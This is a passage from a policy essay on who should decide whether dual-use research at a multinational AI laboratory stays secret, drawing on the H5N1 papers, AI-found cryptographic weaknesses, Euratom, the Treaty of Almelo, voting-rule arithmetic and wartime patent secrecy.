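Ronald Reagan issued the opposite rule in September 1985, as National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Officials had worried for years that the Soviet Union was collecting research from American universities, and in 1982 the Defense Department forced the withdrawal of about a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego. The same year, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that open science accounted for very little of the damaging leakage. The panel thought the United States would stay ahead mainly by making discoveries faster.

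NSDD-189 covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If the government funds such research and wants to control the results, it must classify them. It may not restrict unclassified results unless a statute says so. Agencies should decide whether to classify a project before they fund it, so that scientists know the terms when they start.

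The directive is more limited than its reputation suggests. It is a presidential policy, which a later president could withdraw. It doesn't cover research that companies fund themselves, so it would exclude most of today's leading AI research. It also leaves officials with almost no options between full publication and classification, and in 2011 they badly wanted one.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is an influenza virus that mainly infects birds. By late 2011 doctors had confirmed nearly 600 human cases, about 60 percent of them fatal, but the virus rarely spread from person to person. Two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread more easily. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

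Fouchier's group introduced a few mutations into an Indonesian strain, then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it spread through the air between cages. Researchers use ferrets because the animals catch influenza much as people do. Kawaoka's group took a surface protein from a Vietnamese strain, altered it, and combined it with the virus behind the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The hybrid also spread through the air, but it killed none of the ferrets. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

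The NIH asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside scientists and security experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Its members thought a pandemic with a death rate anything like H5N1's would be so terrible that even a small chance of causing one outweighed the benefits of full publication. The government would create a system for sending the complete papers to scientists and health officials who needed them. The board could only advise, but the journals agreed to wait. In January, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which eventually lasted a year.

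The World Health Organization (WHO) held its own meeting in Geneva in February 2012. The 22 participants included Fouchier, Kawaoka, journal editors, and scientists from countries where the virus was circulating. Most of them worked on influenza and few on security, which may have affected the result. They reached a consensus, without a formal vote, that the journals should publish both papers in full after a delay to review safety and explain the work to the public.

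They had practical reasons. Laboratories in affected countries needed to know the dangerous mutations to look for them in wild viruses, and a paper that left them out would be little use to anyone. Nobody could say who would hold the full versions, who would qualify to read them, or how readers would keep them secret. Fairness was also a concern, because both viruses contained material from countries that had supplied samples. Indonesia had stopped sharing its samples in 2007, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines it couldn't afford. WHO members had settled that dispute with a new agreement only months before the papers came up.

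American officials had meanwhile failed to find a legal way to share the details selectively. Freedom-of-information law might force them to release any unclassified papers they held, and export controls, which exempt published research, might apply if they sent unpublished details abroad. The plan resembled a members-only release, and it failed largely because nobody had set up a system for selective sharing beforehand.

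The board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers and hear a classified briefing on the threat. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The majority said that the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to do harm, that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for a pandemic, and that other countries might stop cooperating if the United States withheld the information. Fouchier had also explained that his virus was less deadly than early reports suggested, since ferrets that caught it through the air had not died. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce this outcome and had not invited enough independent experts.

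The Dutch government then insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send the revised paper to *Science*. An American board and an international meeting had already reached a view, but the government could still have stopped publication by refusing the licence. Fouchier applied under protest and received it in April. His paper appeared in June, a month after Kawaoka's.

There is no public record of anyone using either paper to cause harm. That doesn't prove publication was safe, since a rare outbreak could still be catastrophic. The board's reversal is easier to learn from. Its members had some new facts, but they never had an estimate of how likely misuse was or how much time withholding the details would gain. Acheson's committee had at least attempted such an estimate for the atomic bomb in 1946.

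American policy has since moved the main decision from publication to funding. A 2012 policy told agencies to review research on 15 pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of risky experiment. In 2014 the government paused funding for work that could make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. Policy in late 2026 rests on an executive order that Donald Trump signed in May 2025. Until a new policy was ready, the order suspended federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger harmful properties. It also ended funding for this research in countries such as China and Iran. The White House science office had 120 days to write the new policy and missed the deadline. Because these measures mostly control funding, they avoid the problem of what to do with a dangerous paper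 that already exists.

### How long cryptographic secrets have lasted

Cryptography offers some of the clearest evidence on how long a withheld discovery stays secret. In 1974, IBM researchers designing a cipher that became an American standard discovered a powerful general method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the cipher against it and agreed with the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps to protect American ones, to keep the method secret. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990, some 16 years later.

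Secrecy succeeded in that case, but because IBM could not explain its design choices, outsiders suspected for years that the NSA had planted a weakness in the cipher.

In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised the method now known as RSA, which lets strangers communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. GCHQ kept it secret, but three researchers at MIT found it independently in 1977, even though there were very few cryptographers outside government then. AI models can now do some of the same work in days.

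### HAWK and the lattice papers

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model did the research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each lost bit halves the attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

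Publication did little harm because the findings did not affect any system in production, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains. According to the trade site PostQuantum.com, HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, so the main effect was to remove a weak candidate before anyone relied on it.

Other people could also check the claim themselves. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that an attack like this one runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme. The discoverer can share the code, and anyone can test whether it recovers keys and forges signatures. Anthropic's other result that day, a faster attack on a shortened form of the widely used cipher AES, was harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps in such cases, but Green warns that human experts often still have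 to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

Green also said that "this could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", the study of how to break codes (quoted in Willison, 2026). Organisations are replacing the older methods with post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, and a flaw is much easier to fix before a new standard is in use everywhere.

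The four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November were more sensitive, because they concerned standards that organisations were already adopting. These standards rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The problems seem to be very hard even for quantum computers. One paper presented a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, that solves some of them far faster than any previously known method. The other three supported the security of some lattice systems.

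The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods. On 3 December the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets those standards, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

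Readers of the papers therefore had a warning, the full argument, computer-checked proofs and two expert opinions. Experts who disagreed with the panel or NIST could point to a particular step. A sole laboratory would most want to copy this approach, but it was possible only because the attack posed no practical threat yet.

### The weaknesses announced in December

In the next disclosure, a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the American government, and then consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not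 name the algorithms, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

The announcement followed several confusing days. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. Its advisory mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies but gave no details (reproduced in part in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The same day, the NSA and two other bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, and that the price of Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, plunged.

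Without the details, people guessed at what was affected. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and told people to assume that anything using RSA or another common method was affected. But two people familiar with the findings told the *Financial Times* that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version that protects much online banking, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Both statements could be true if Prince was giving cautious advice rather than describing the finding, but a bank's security staff had no way to know whether he was.

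Britain had also learned of the discovery from the United States. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying the centre had heard about it through classified channels. Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. When journalists asked who had made it and why the details were secret, he said those were questions for the NSA. Britain had enough information to reassure its public, but apparently had not made the decision to keep the details secret.

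The case for withholding the methods was good because the defence, although it already exists, takes years to install. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a test for this. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to switch to safe encryption, and *z* the years until an attacker can break the old encryption. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some data will be exposed, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later.

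Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. Britain's target for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, about four years away. A British record that must stay secret for ten years is therefore safe only if the old encryption methods last for 14 years. Withholding the attack helps the old methods last longer, and warning people speeds up the switch. A warning can also shorten the time the old methods last, since attackers learn from it that there is an attack to find.

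Two companies had separately found weaknesses within months, so other groups with similar models could probably do the same. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If so, withholding the method will probably protect people for much less than four years, and most of the benefit will come from the warning.

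### The request to stop looking

The NSA wanted to control the research as well as the results. According to Faisal's summary of a *New York Times* report, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that both companies and Google had paused this research. One said that Anthropic had been waiting since October.

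The NSA was also considering permanent rules. People in the AI industry would need American security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, companies would limit what their customers could do, and the NSA would see any important code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to control the export of strong encryption and eventually gave up.

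A clearance rule would be closer to the nuclear default than to NSDD-189, because it would put some mathematics off limits before anyone had discovered it. But Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act openly, while the AI companies and the NSA negotiated in private. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likens the agency's wider review of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime. He reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, though he thinks it handled the encryption problem sensibly.

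Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role, calling code-breaking a special case and saying that officials were right to decide "who sees what when". The companies' joint statement was less deferential. It cited the view of Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

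*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Cryptographers trust a system because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. If people stop trying, the system is no stronger, and its users know less about how secure it is. No one can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies, either. According to EconoTimes' summary of the article, *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), the recent findings make adaptable defences more important but don't show that current encryption is failing.

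Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, put the objection more bluntly when he told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." This is a strong argument against a long pause by one country, but a weaker one against the short delay that Goldwasser accepts, in which a method is withheld while people install a defence. The NSA's supporters could reply that China might steal the work, a fear that VandeHei attributes to intelligence officials. Better security at the companies would address that without stopping the research.

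### If the laboratory belonged to many governments

In the nuclear and cryptographic cases, one government could decide whether to withhold the research, at least within its own borders. A sole international laboratory would have no equivalent of the NSA to consult. Its members would also disagree about what counted as harm, whatever voting rules they adopted. Many governments have agencies that break codes as well as agencies that protect them. If the laboratory found a weakness in encryption that every member used, a government that learned of it a week before the others could use that time to read its neighbours' messages.

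The laboratory could reduce this danger by warning all its members at the same time. The warning should name the affected systems and the replacement but not describe the attack. It would probably leak within days, so the laboratory might as well publish it from the start. It would also need to give more detail than the American agencies did in December, since banks and hospitals can't set priorities without knowing which systems are weak.

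National clearances would cause problems for the laboratory's own staff. One of Reuters's sources said that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified in a way that barred them from reading it. At a sole laboratory, almost every scientist would be a foreigner to any given member state. The laboratory would need its own clearance, recognised by all members. Otherwise, each government could deny access to most of the people who understood the problem.

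A working treaty would weaken Soghoian's objection, but less for mathematics than for AI methods, because someone might make a mathematical discovery with an already downloaded model and no large training run. In December, outsiders could take some comfort because two rival companies had reported similar findings and a British agency had called the discovery valid. A sole laboratory would have no rivals to support its claims, so if it announced a secret weakness, members would need access for their own experts before spending billions to replace their systems.

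The bird flu case is the closest to an international decision, and its main problem was that deliberation began too late. By the time the American board met, the experiments were over and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. Before approving a risky project, a sole laboratory could decide who would receive the results and set up a secure system for sharing them. If its members could not agree on this, they could refuse to approve the project.

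## Who should decide what is dual-use in a laboratory owned by many states?

Someone would need the power to keep a sole laboratory's results secret. Hausenloy and colleagues don't say who would have it at MAGIC, and under Forethought's plan the United States could decide most cases alone. The main candidates are the laboratory's director, a review board of its own staff, a council of member states, a panel of independent scientists, and the host country's government. The table roughly compares them.

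| Who decides | Expertise | Speed | Conflict of interest | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Good on AI, weaker on weapons or codes | Hours | Gains from successes, suffers from failures | The council can dismiss a director |
| Internal review board | Best on the laboratory's own methods | Days | Judges colleagues' work | Weak unless it reports to outsiders |
| Council of member states | Borrowed from national agencies | Weeks or months | Military and commercial rivalry | Answers to governments |
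| Independent panel | Broad, if it has access | Weeks | Smallest | Weak, since few people can remove a member |
| Host state | Strong on security if it is a major power | Days | Could keep results for itself | Answers only to its own citizens |

The director could stop a paper within hours, which matters if its author is about to speak at a conference. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the Director-General of its technical body a similar emergency power to change the boundaries of restricted research at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless an executive council of member states approves it. A time limit like this can keep a mistaken restriction short, but nobody can recall a paper that people have read. It would therefore make sense to let the director act alone to delay a paper but not to approve a risky one. The power to delay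 also needs a limit, because a director might use it to hold back reports of the laboratory's own accidents.

A board of the laboratory's scientists would understand the work best, but its members would be judging their friends and perhaps their own next paper. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, an essay about the danger of one person acting for a whole group, Armstrong (2016) describes this problem in research that made flu viruses more dangerous. When outsiders objected, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, and naturally defended their own field. These habits developed to deal with ordinary laboratory risks, and Armstrong sees no reason to expect them to work for rare catastrophes.

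Member states would own the laboratory, so a council of their representatives has the strongest claim to the final decision. Most representatives would be officials who relied on their national agencies for advice, including agencies that might want to use the result. They would also need to see a paper to judge it, so every government on the council would have a copy before the vote to classify it. The council could vote on a summary instead, but then it would depend on whoever wrote the summary.

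Outside scientists would have less to gain from either decision. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new international bodies, reports concerns that expert panels on AI may not get the data they need and that politics may stop them from agreeing. Member states could solve the first problem by writing the panel's access into the treaty, but they would find it harder to keep politics out of the appointments. The choice of experts can also determine the decision in advance, as may have happened at the 2012 meeting on the bird flu papers.

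The host state would have some power over publication even if the treaty gave it none, because its export laws apply to documents that leave the country. The Dutch government, for example, demanded an export licence for Fouchier's bird flu paper. Forethought proposes putting half of its project's data centres in the United States and giving the leaders of every founding member a way to shut them down if the Americans tried to take control. But shutting down data centres can't make a host release a paper, so the founding treaty would need to exempt the laboratory's papers from the host's export controls and secrecy laws.

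No candidate is suited to all of the work, so the founders would probably divide it. The board could clear routine papers, the panel could advise on difficult ones, and the council could settle disputes. The council would still need a voting rule, and two European treaties show why the choice of rule matters.

### How Euratom grades its research

Six countries founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in 1957 to develop civil nuclear power together. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) deals with secrets in Articles 24 to 27. Article 24 covers results of Euratom's own research whose disclosure could harm the defence interests of at least one member state.

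When the European Commission, which runs the research, thinks a result belongs in this group, it gives the result a provisional security grade and sends it to every member state. The states have three months to ask for the same grade, a different one or none. The strictest grade that any state requests then applies, even if the other 26 want to publish. The Council, where the governments sit, can lower the grade at any time, but only unanimously, so the state that asked for secrecy must agree.

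Other provisions reduce the burden this places on everyone else. A member state can require the Commission to license a secret invention for that state's own needs. A government that classifies an invention can't stop the inventor from applying for patents in the other member states, which must also keep it secret. The classifying government must also compensate the applicant for any loss, under its national law. Applying for a patent outside the member states requires the consent of all of them, but a state that doesn't respond within six months is treated as having agreed.

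Euratom (1958) adopted a regulation with four grades of secrecy, from "Eura – Restricted" for information whose release would affect a state's defence interests to "Eura – Top Secret" for information whose release would have extremely serious consequences. Officials may use the grades "only to the extent strictly necessary". They must grade each document by its contents, not its subject, so a harmless paper about a secret machine can stay open.

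Under the regulation, a person's home country does the background check, and every other member state accepts the clearance. However, if the home country objects to one of Euratom's own staff, Euratom can't clear that person. The same rule would spare an AI laboratory ten separate checks on each scientist, but a government could use it to keep its critics away from sensitive work.

Euratom's strict grading rule would do more harm at a sole laboratory, where classifying research could stop a whole field. Euratom's members could always do sensitive research in national programmes, as France did to build its bomb. Euratom's test for classification is also too narrow for AI because it covers only defence. It might not apply to a paper that helped criminals but no army, and it leaves out the benefits of publishing.

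### How three countries share centrifuge secrets

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970. The UK Government published it as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). Gas centrifuges spin uranium at high speed to concentrate the kind that splits easily. They can make fuel for power stations or, with more spinning, material for bombs, so nearly everything about them is dual-use. The treaty led to the company Urenco, which still enriches uranium.

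The arrangement is a partial monopoly. None of the three governments may exploit centrifuges commercially outside the joint enterprise. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the enterprise, which has four months to accept.

A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the work and makes all its decisions unanimously. It decides questions about classification and any proposal to send the shared knowledge outside the three countries. Information that a country brings keeps its original grade, which the countries that receive it can't lower without permission. The committee applies a common policy to discoveries the partners make together. A table in the treaty matches the countries' classification labels, so British "Secret" equals German "Geheim". Each government names an agency to apply the rules at home and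 prosecutes leaks on its territory.

Specialists do much of the detailed work. Nonproarchive's *Pages 165-171 from FCO 96/1077* (2023) describes a German official's letter about the committee's Working Group on Security and Classification. The group told the committee that it should not have made a particular request to Urenco. The committee assigned the group some revisions on 19 September 1979, the group met in mid-October, and the letter enclosing its report is dated 18 December. Three months is a reasonable time for revising the rules but would be slow for reviewing a single paper.

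Urenco's treaty has been in force since 1971, so governments can evidently share classification for decades, although the arrangement didn't prevent the theft of Urenco's designs in the 1970s. But the three partners were close allies who all wanted to sell enriched uranium, and unanimity is easier to reach with only three governments.

### How the voting rule changes the outcome

Suppose that ten member states review every paper, that any one of them can classify it, and that each wrongly objects to 10 percent of harmless papers. If their mistakes are independent, all ten would approve only 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, of harmless papers, and the other 65 percent would stay secret. That share rises with the number of members. Under the same assumptions, the Almelo treaty's three members would block 27 percent of harmless papers, Euratom's original six 47 percent, and its present 27 members 94 percent.

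Now suppose that any state can release a paper, and that each wrongly judges a dangerous paper to be safe 10 percent of the time. The same arithmetic gives a 65 percent chance that at least one state releases it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

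Nobody in the example is selfish. Each scientist estimates whether publishing would do more good than harm, each estimate contains some random error, and the work is published if the most optimistic scientist approves. If *p* is the chance that one person wrongly approves, the chance that at least one of *N* people does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Bostrom and colleagues work through a case in which the action's net harm equals one standard deviation of people's errors. One person deciding alone would wrongly act about 16 percent of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one acts is about half.

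Large groups often decide better than small ones because individual errors cancel out in the average. The unilateralist's curse arises when the member with the most extreme opinion decides instead. Bostrom and colleagues note that a veto creates the same problem in reverse, since the most pessimistic member decides for everyone. They suggest that members share their evidence, though they acknowledge that sharing may itself be the harmful act. They also suggest that anyone able to act alone should first imagine that everybody else disagrees, and ask who is more likely to be wrong. In another version of their model, a person in a group of four should act only if the benefit seems at least one standard deviation above zero.

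A government might not be willing to doubt its own judgement that much. A voting rule that requires several objections before a paper becomes secret can have much the same effect. The table is based on the same ten states and 10 percent error rate, and on the assumption that the states make mistakes independently, both in wrongly objecting and in wrongly failing to object.

| Objections needed to classify | Harmless papers kept secret | Dangerous papers released |
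|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 2 | 26% | 1 in 110 million |
| 3 | 7% | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 6 | 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 600 |
| 8 | 1 in 2.7 million | 7% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

Requiring three objections instead of one to block a paper frees about nine in ten of the harmless papers that a single veto would block, and adds almost no danger. Requiring six, a simple majority, would wrongly release or classify very few papers. But a wrongful release is permanent and could be catastrophic, while the laboratory can correct a wrongful classification later. The founders might therefore prefer to require three or four objections rather than six.

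Real councils would do worse than the table shows, because states share intelligence and follow their allies. If six of the ten members always vote together, a majority rule is wrong whenever that bloc is wrong, which is 10 percent of the time in both directions. The American majority in Forethought's plan would have the same effect in ordinary decisions. If members recorded their views before hearing anyone else's, some of their mistakes would stay independent. But no voting rule can fix deliberate objections, such as those from a state that wants to keep a useful method from its neighbours.

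*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who ignored the majority have often done great good, and that most societies already discourage them too much. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if everyone had always followed their advice. But the essay accepts that sharing weapons technology needs particular caution. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for new technologies with little regulation and a small chance of disaster, and gives future AI as an example. The essay's argument is much stronger for the laboratory's work on astronomy or medicine, and a council has little reason to vote on those papers.

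### How MIRI's draft treaty restricts research

The draft by Scher and colleagues contains some of the most detailed rules yet proposed for deciding which AI research is too dangerous. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the draft with nuclear non-proliferation agreements. The draft would mostly stop dangerous research everywhere rather than move it into a joint laboratory, but such a laboratory could use the draft's definitions.

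The draft restricts only research that would "materially advance" the world towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds of such research: training methods that greatly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computing it needs, methods for training outside monitored facilities, better ways to manufacture AI chips, and better chip designs. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, stays unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general abilities towards superintelligence.

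A Research Controls division, with a representative from every member state, would classify restricted research as either controlled or banned. Scientists could continue controlled research under monitoring, but nobody could do, fund, teach or publish banned research. Researchers could ask the division where the boundary lies and request changes to it. The executive council would hold the real power. Its first members would be the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. A single veto could therefore keep a pointless ban in place, or end an emergency restriction that everyone else wanted to keep.

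Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations, and give people a secure way to report restricted discoveries they made by accident. American and Chinese officials would interview scientists who used to do restricted work, perhaps with someone from the scientist's own government watching. The division could also monitor where these scientists work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Another version, *Article IX* on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book by MIRI's leaders, would have an international agency do the interviews and audits, and the agency could also track the scientists' whereabouts.

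Scher and colleagues think monitoring is feasible because few people can do this work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of the field.

Much of the draft depends on vague words. A scientist testing a new training method can't know beforehand whether it will "significantly" increase a model's abilities, so they may not know whether the experiment is legal until it is over. The division could rule on experiments in advance, but it would face the same uncertainty. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the treaty, Scher (2025) acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity. The draft also concedes that a few researchers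 with ordinary computers might pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed.

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it here because better algorithms would keep advancing AI if only computing were limited. They also admit that a government could abuse the power to track researchers, and suggest narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency as safeguards. Their main reply is that an unrestricted race would be worse, since it might leave superintelligence in the hands of a few people. This supports having some treaty, but it doesn't show that theirs needs to track researchers.

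The definitions would work better inside a sole laboratory, because reviewers could measure how much computing a method saves before deciding whether to publish it. Nobody would risk prison because an approved experiment worked well enough to fall under the definitions. Reviewers would still need to replace "significantly" with a number, such as the computing saved by a year of ordinary progress.

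### Rules for starting and ending secrecy

The default determines what happens to a paper when reviewers disagree or never reach it. Under a unanimity rule, the default matters more than the vote. One cautious state can block a paper if it stays secret until all ten states agree to release it, and one careless state can release a paper if it becomes public unless all ten agree to classify it. The Treaty of Almelo makes secrecy the default for information leaving the three countries.

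A closed default, like the American rule on nuclear secrets, prevents irreversible mistakes but lets harmless papers pile up. An open default with a short waiting period forces reviewers to act, but a busy reviewer may let a dangerous paper through. The laboratory could set different defaults for different material, keeping new training methods closed until someone approves them and releasing incident reports after 30 days unless someone gives a reason to wait.

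Time limits keep research from staying secret just because nobody remembers to release it. Euratom already asks a state that wants to classify a patent application to estimate how long it should stay secret. A limit of, say, two years would suit AI methods that outsiders are likely to rediscover. After that, anyone who wanted more secrecy would have to win a new vote.

A paper can remain dangerous after its secrecy is due to expire, though, and each review is another chance to release it by mistake. If six of ten states must object to keep a paper secret, the chance of a wrongful release is about 1 in 600 at each review. Over 20 annual reviews, it rises to about 3 percent if mistakes at one review are independent of those at the others. For the most dangerous results, such as a recipe for a pathogen, the laboratory should review the secrecy rarely and require fewer objections to continue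 it.

An appeal can correct a bad decision and makes reviewers explain themselves, but it also takes time and reveals the secret to more people. Under the Treaty of Almelo, disputes between governments go to the Joint Committee, then to direct talks, and then to three arbitrators, whose majority decision is final. But any of the governments can block arbitration on security grounds, which could keep most classification disputes from reaching the arbitrators. Scientists also cannot use the procedure. A sole laboratory would do better with a small standing panel of security-cleared judges and technical experts, which would hear appeals from authors as well as states and decide within a fixed time.

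A public register would list the results the laboratory had withheld, with dates and reasons. Outsiders could see whether secrecy was growing, and journalists could ask why a category had doubled. Scientists could later prove they had made a discovery first, as the delayed uranium papers of 1940 kept their original submission dates. But a rival can learn from a title alone what is possible. Euratom keeps an internal register of who holds its secret and top secret documents, and its staff must keep references to those documents to a minimum.

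A compromise would be to publish yearly totals of withheld papers by broad category, along with a digital fingerprint of each paper, which is a short code that a computer calculates from the document. Readers can't reconstruct a paper from its fingerprint, but once the paper comes out, anyone can check that the two match. This would stop the laboratory from altering a withheld paper or denying that it existed. Until the paper came out, outsiders could not tell whether the secrecy was justified, so an inspector with full access would have to check that for them.

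Recusal means that a state with a special interest in a decision doesn't vote on it. If the laboratory found a flaw in an encryption method, for example, a government whose spies were already exploiting the flaw would have a reason to keep it secret. Almelo has a similar rule for when the governments can't agree on an arbitrator. The president of the European Court of Human Rights appoints one, but if the president comes from one of the countries involved, a judge who doesn't makes the appointment instead.

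Recusal is harder to apply to AI because almost every state has an interest in almost every important result. A government that is exploiting a flaw is also unlikely to admit it, and powerful states might refuse to join a laboratory that could take away their votes. The council could let an interested state speak but not vote on specific matters, such as reports of its own violations. On other matters, it could adapt Euratom's compensation rule by making states pay for the secrecy they request, perhaps into a fund for the scientists and members who lose out. The charge would give governments some reason to be selective in their objections, though it might not deter rich ones.

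## Does secret research remain good science?

Any voting rule will keep some correct and useful papers secret. The harm depends on how publication benefits a science, and on whether a laboratory with no rivals could get the same benefits while keeping its research secret.

Publication lets people who have no stake in a result check it. In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent 730 kilometres from CERN to a laboratory in Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. They had spent months looking for a mistake, and published partly so that others could look too. Early in 2012 they found a badly connected optical cable in their timing system. About six months after the original report, ICARUS, a separate experiment in the same Italian laboratory, measured the neutrinos travelling at the speed of light.

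Journals also record who discovered something and when. Scientists get jobs and prizes based on that record, so they have a reason to disclose their work promptly and to be careful with it. Readers also use results in ways the authors never considered, as the designers of H3 did with the research on induction heads.

If a sole laboratory classified its work, its researchers could still read some of each other's work and correct it. But unless the laboratory set up a second team itself, there would be no independent check like the ICARUS experiment, which tested OPERA's report of faster-than-light neutrinos. Nobody outside the laboratory could build on its results either.

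### American patents in the Second World War

Economists have measured some of these losses in wartime. In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to order inventors to keep their applications secret, and disobedience was soon punishable by up to two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 orders, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, and lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. The economist Daniel Gross used this sudden end as a natural experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), since secrecy could last five years for an invention filed in 1940 but only months for one filed in 1945.

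Officials chose the important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same class and year. Gross therefore looked at how this gap changed with the filing date. Among inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, which had usually stayed secret longest. The difference came mainly from citations by inventions filed three or four years after the original, and then faded. People did eventually use the secret ideas, but some follow-up work never appeared.

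Inventors also left the affected subjects. The table compares patent holders who had all their wartime applications in a technical area made secret with those who had almost none made secret. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, between the two groups' changes since the early 1930s in the chance of filing any patent in that area.

| Patent holders | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
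| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Without wartime research contracts | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| With fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| With wartime research contracts | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The policy did keep secrets. New technical words from secret patents became more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the orders ended. The chemical company Du Pont listed almost none of the terms from secret patents in its 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but about 10 percent of similar terms from open patents.

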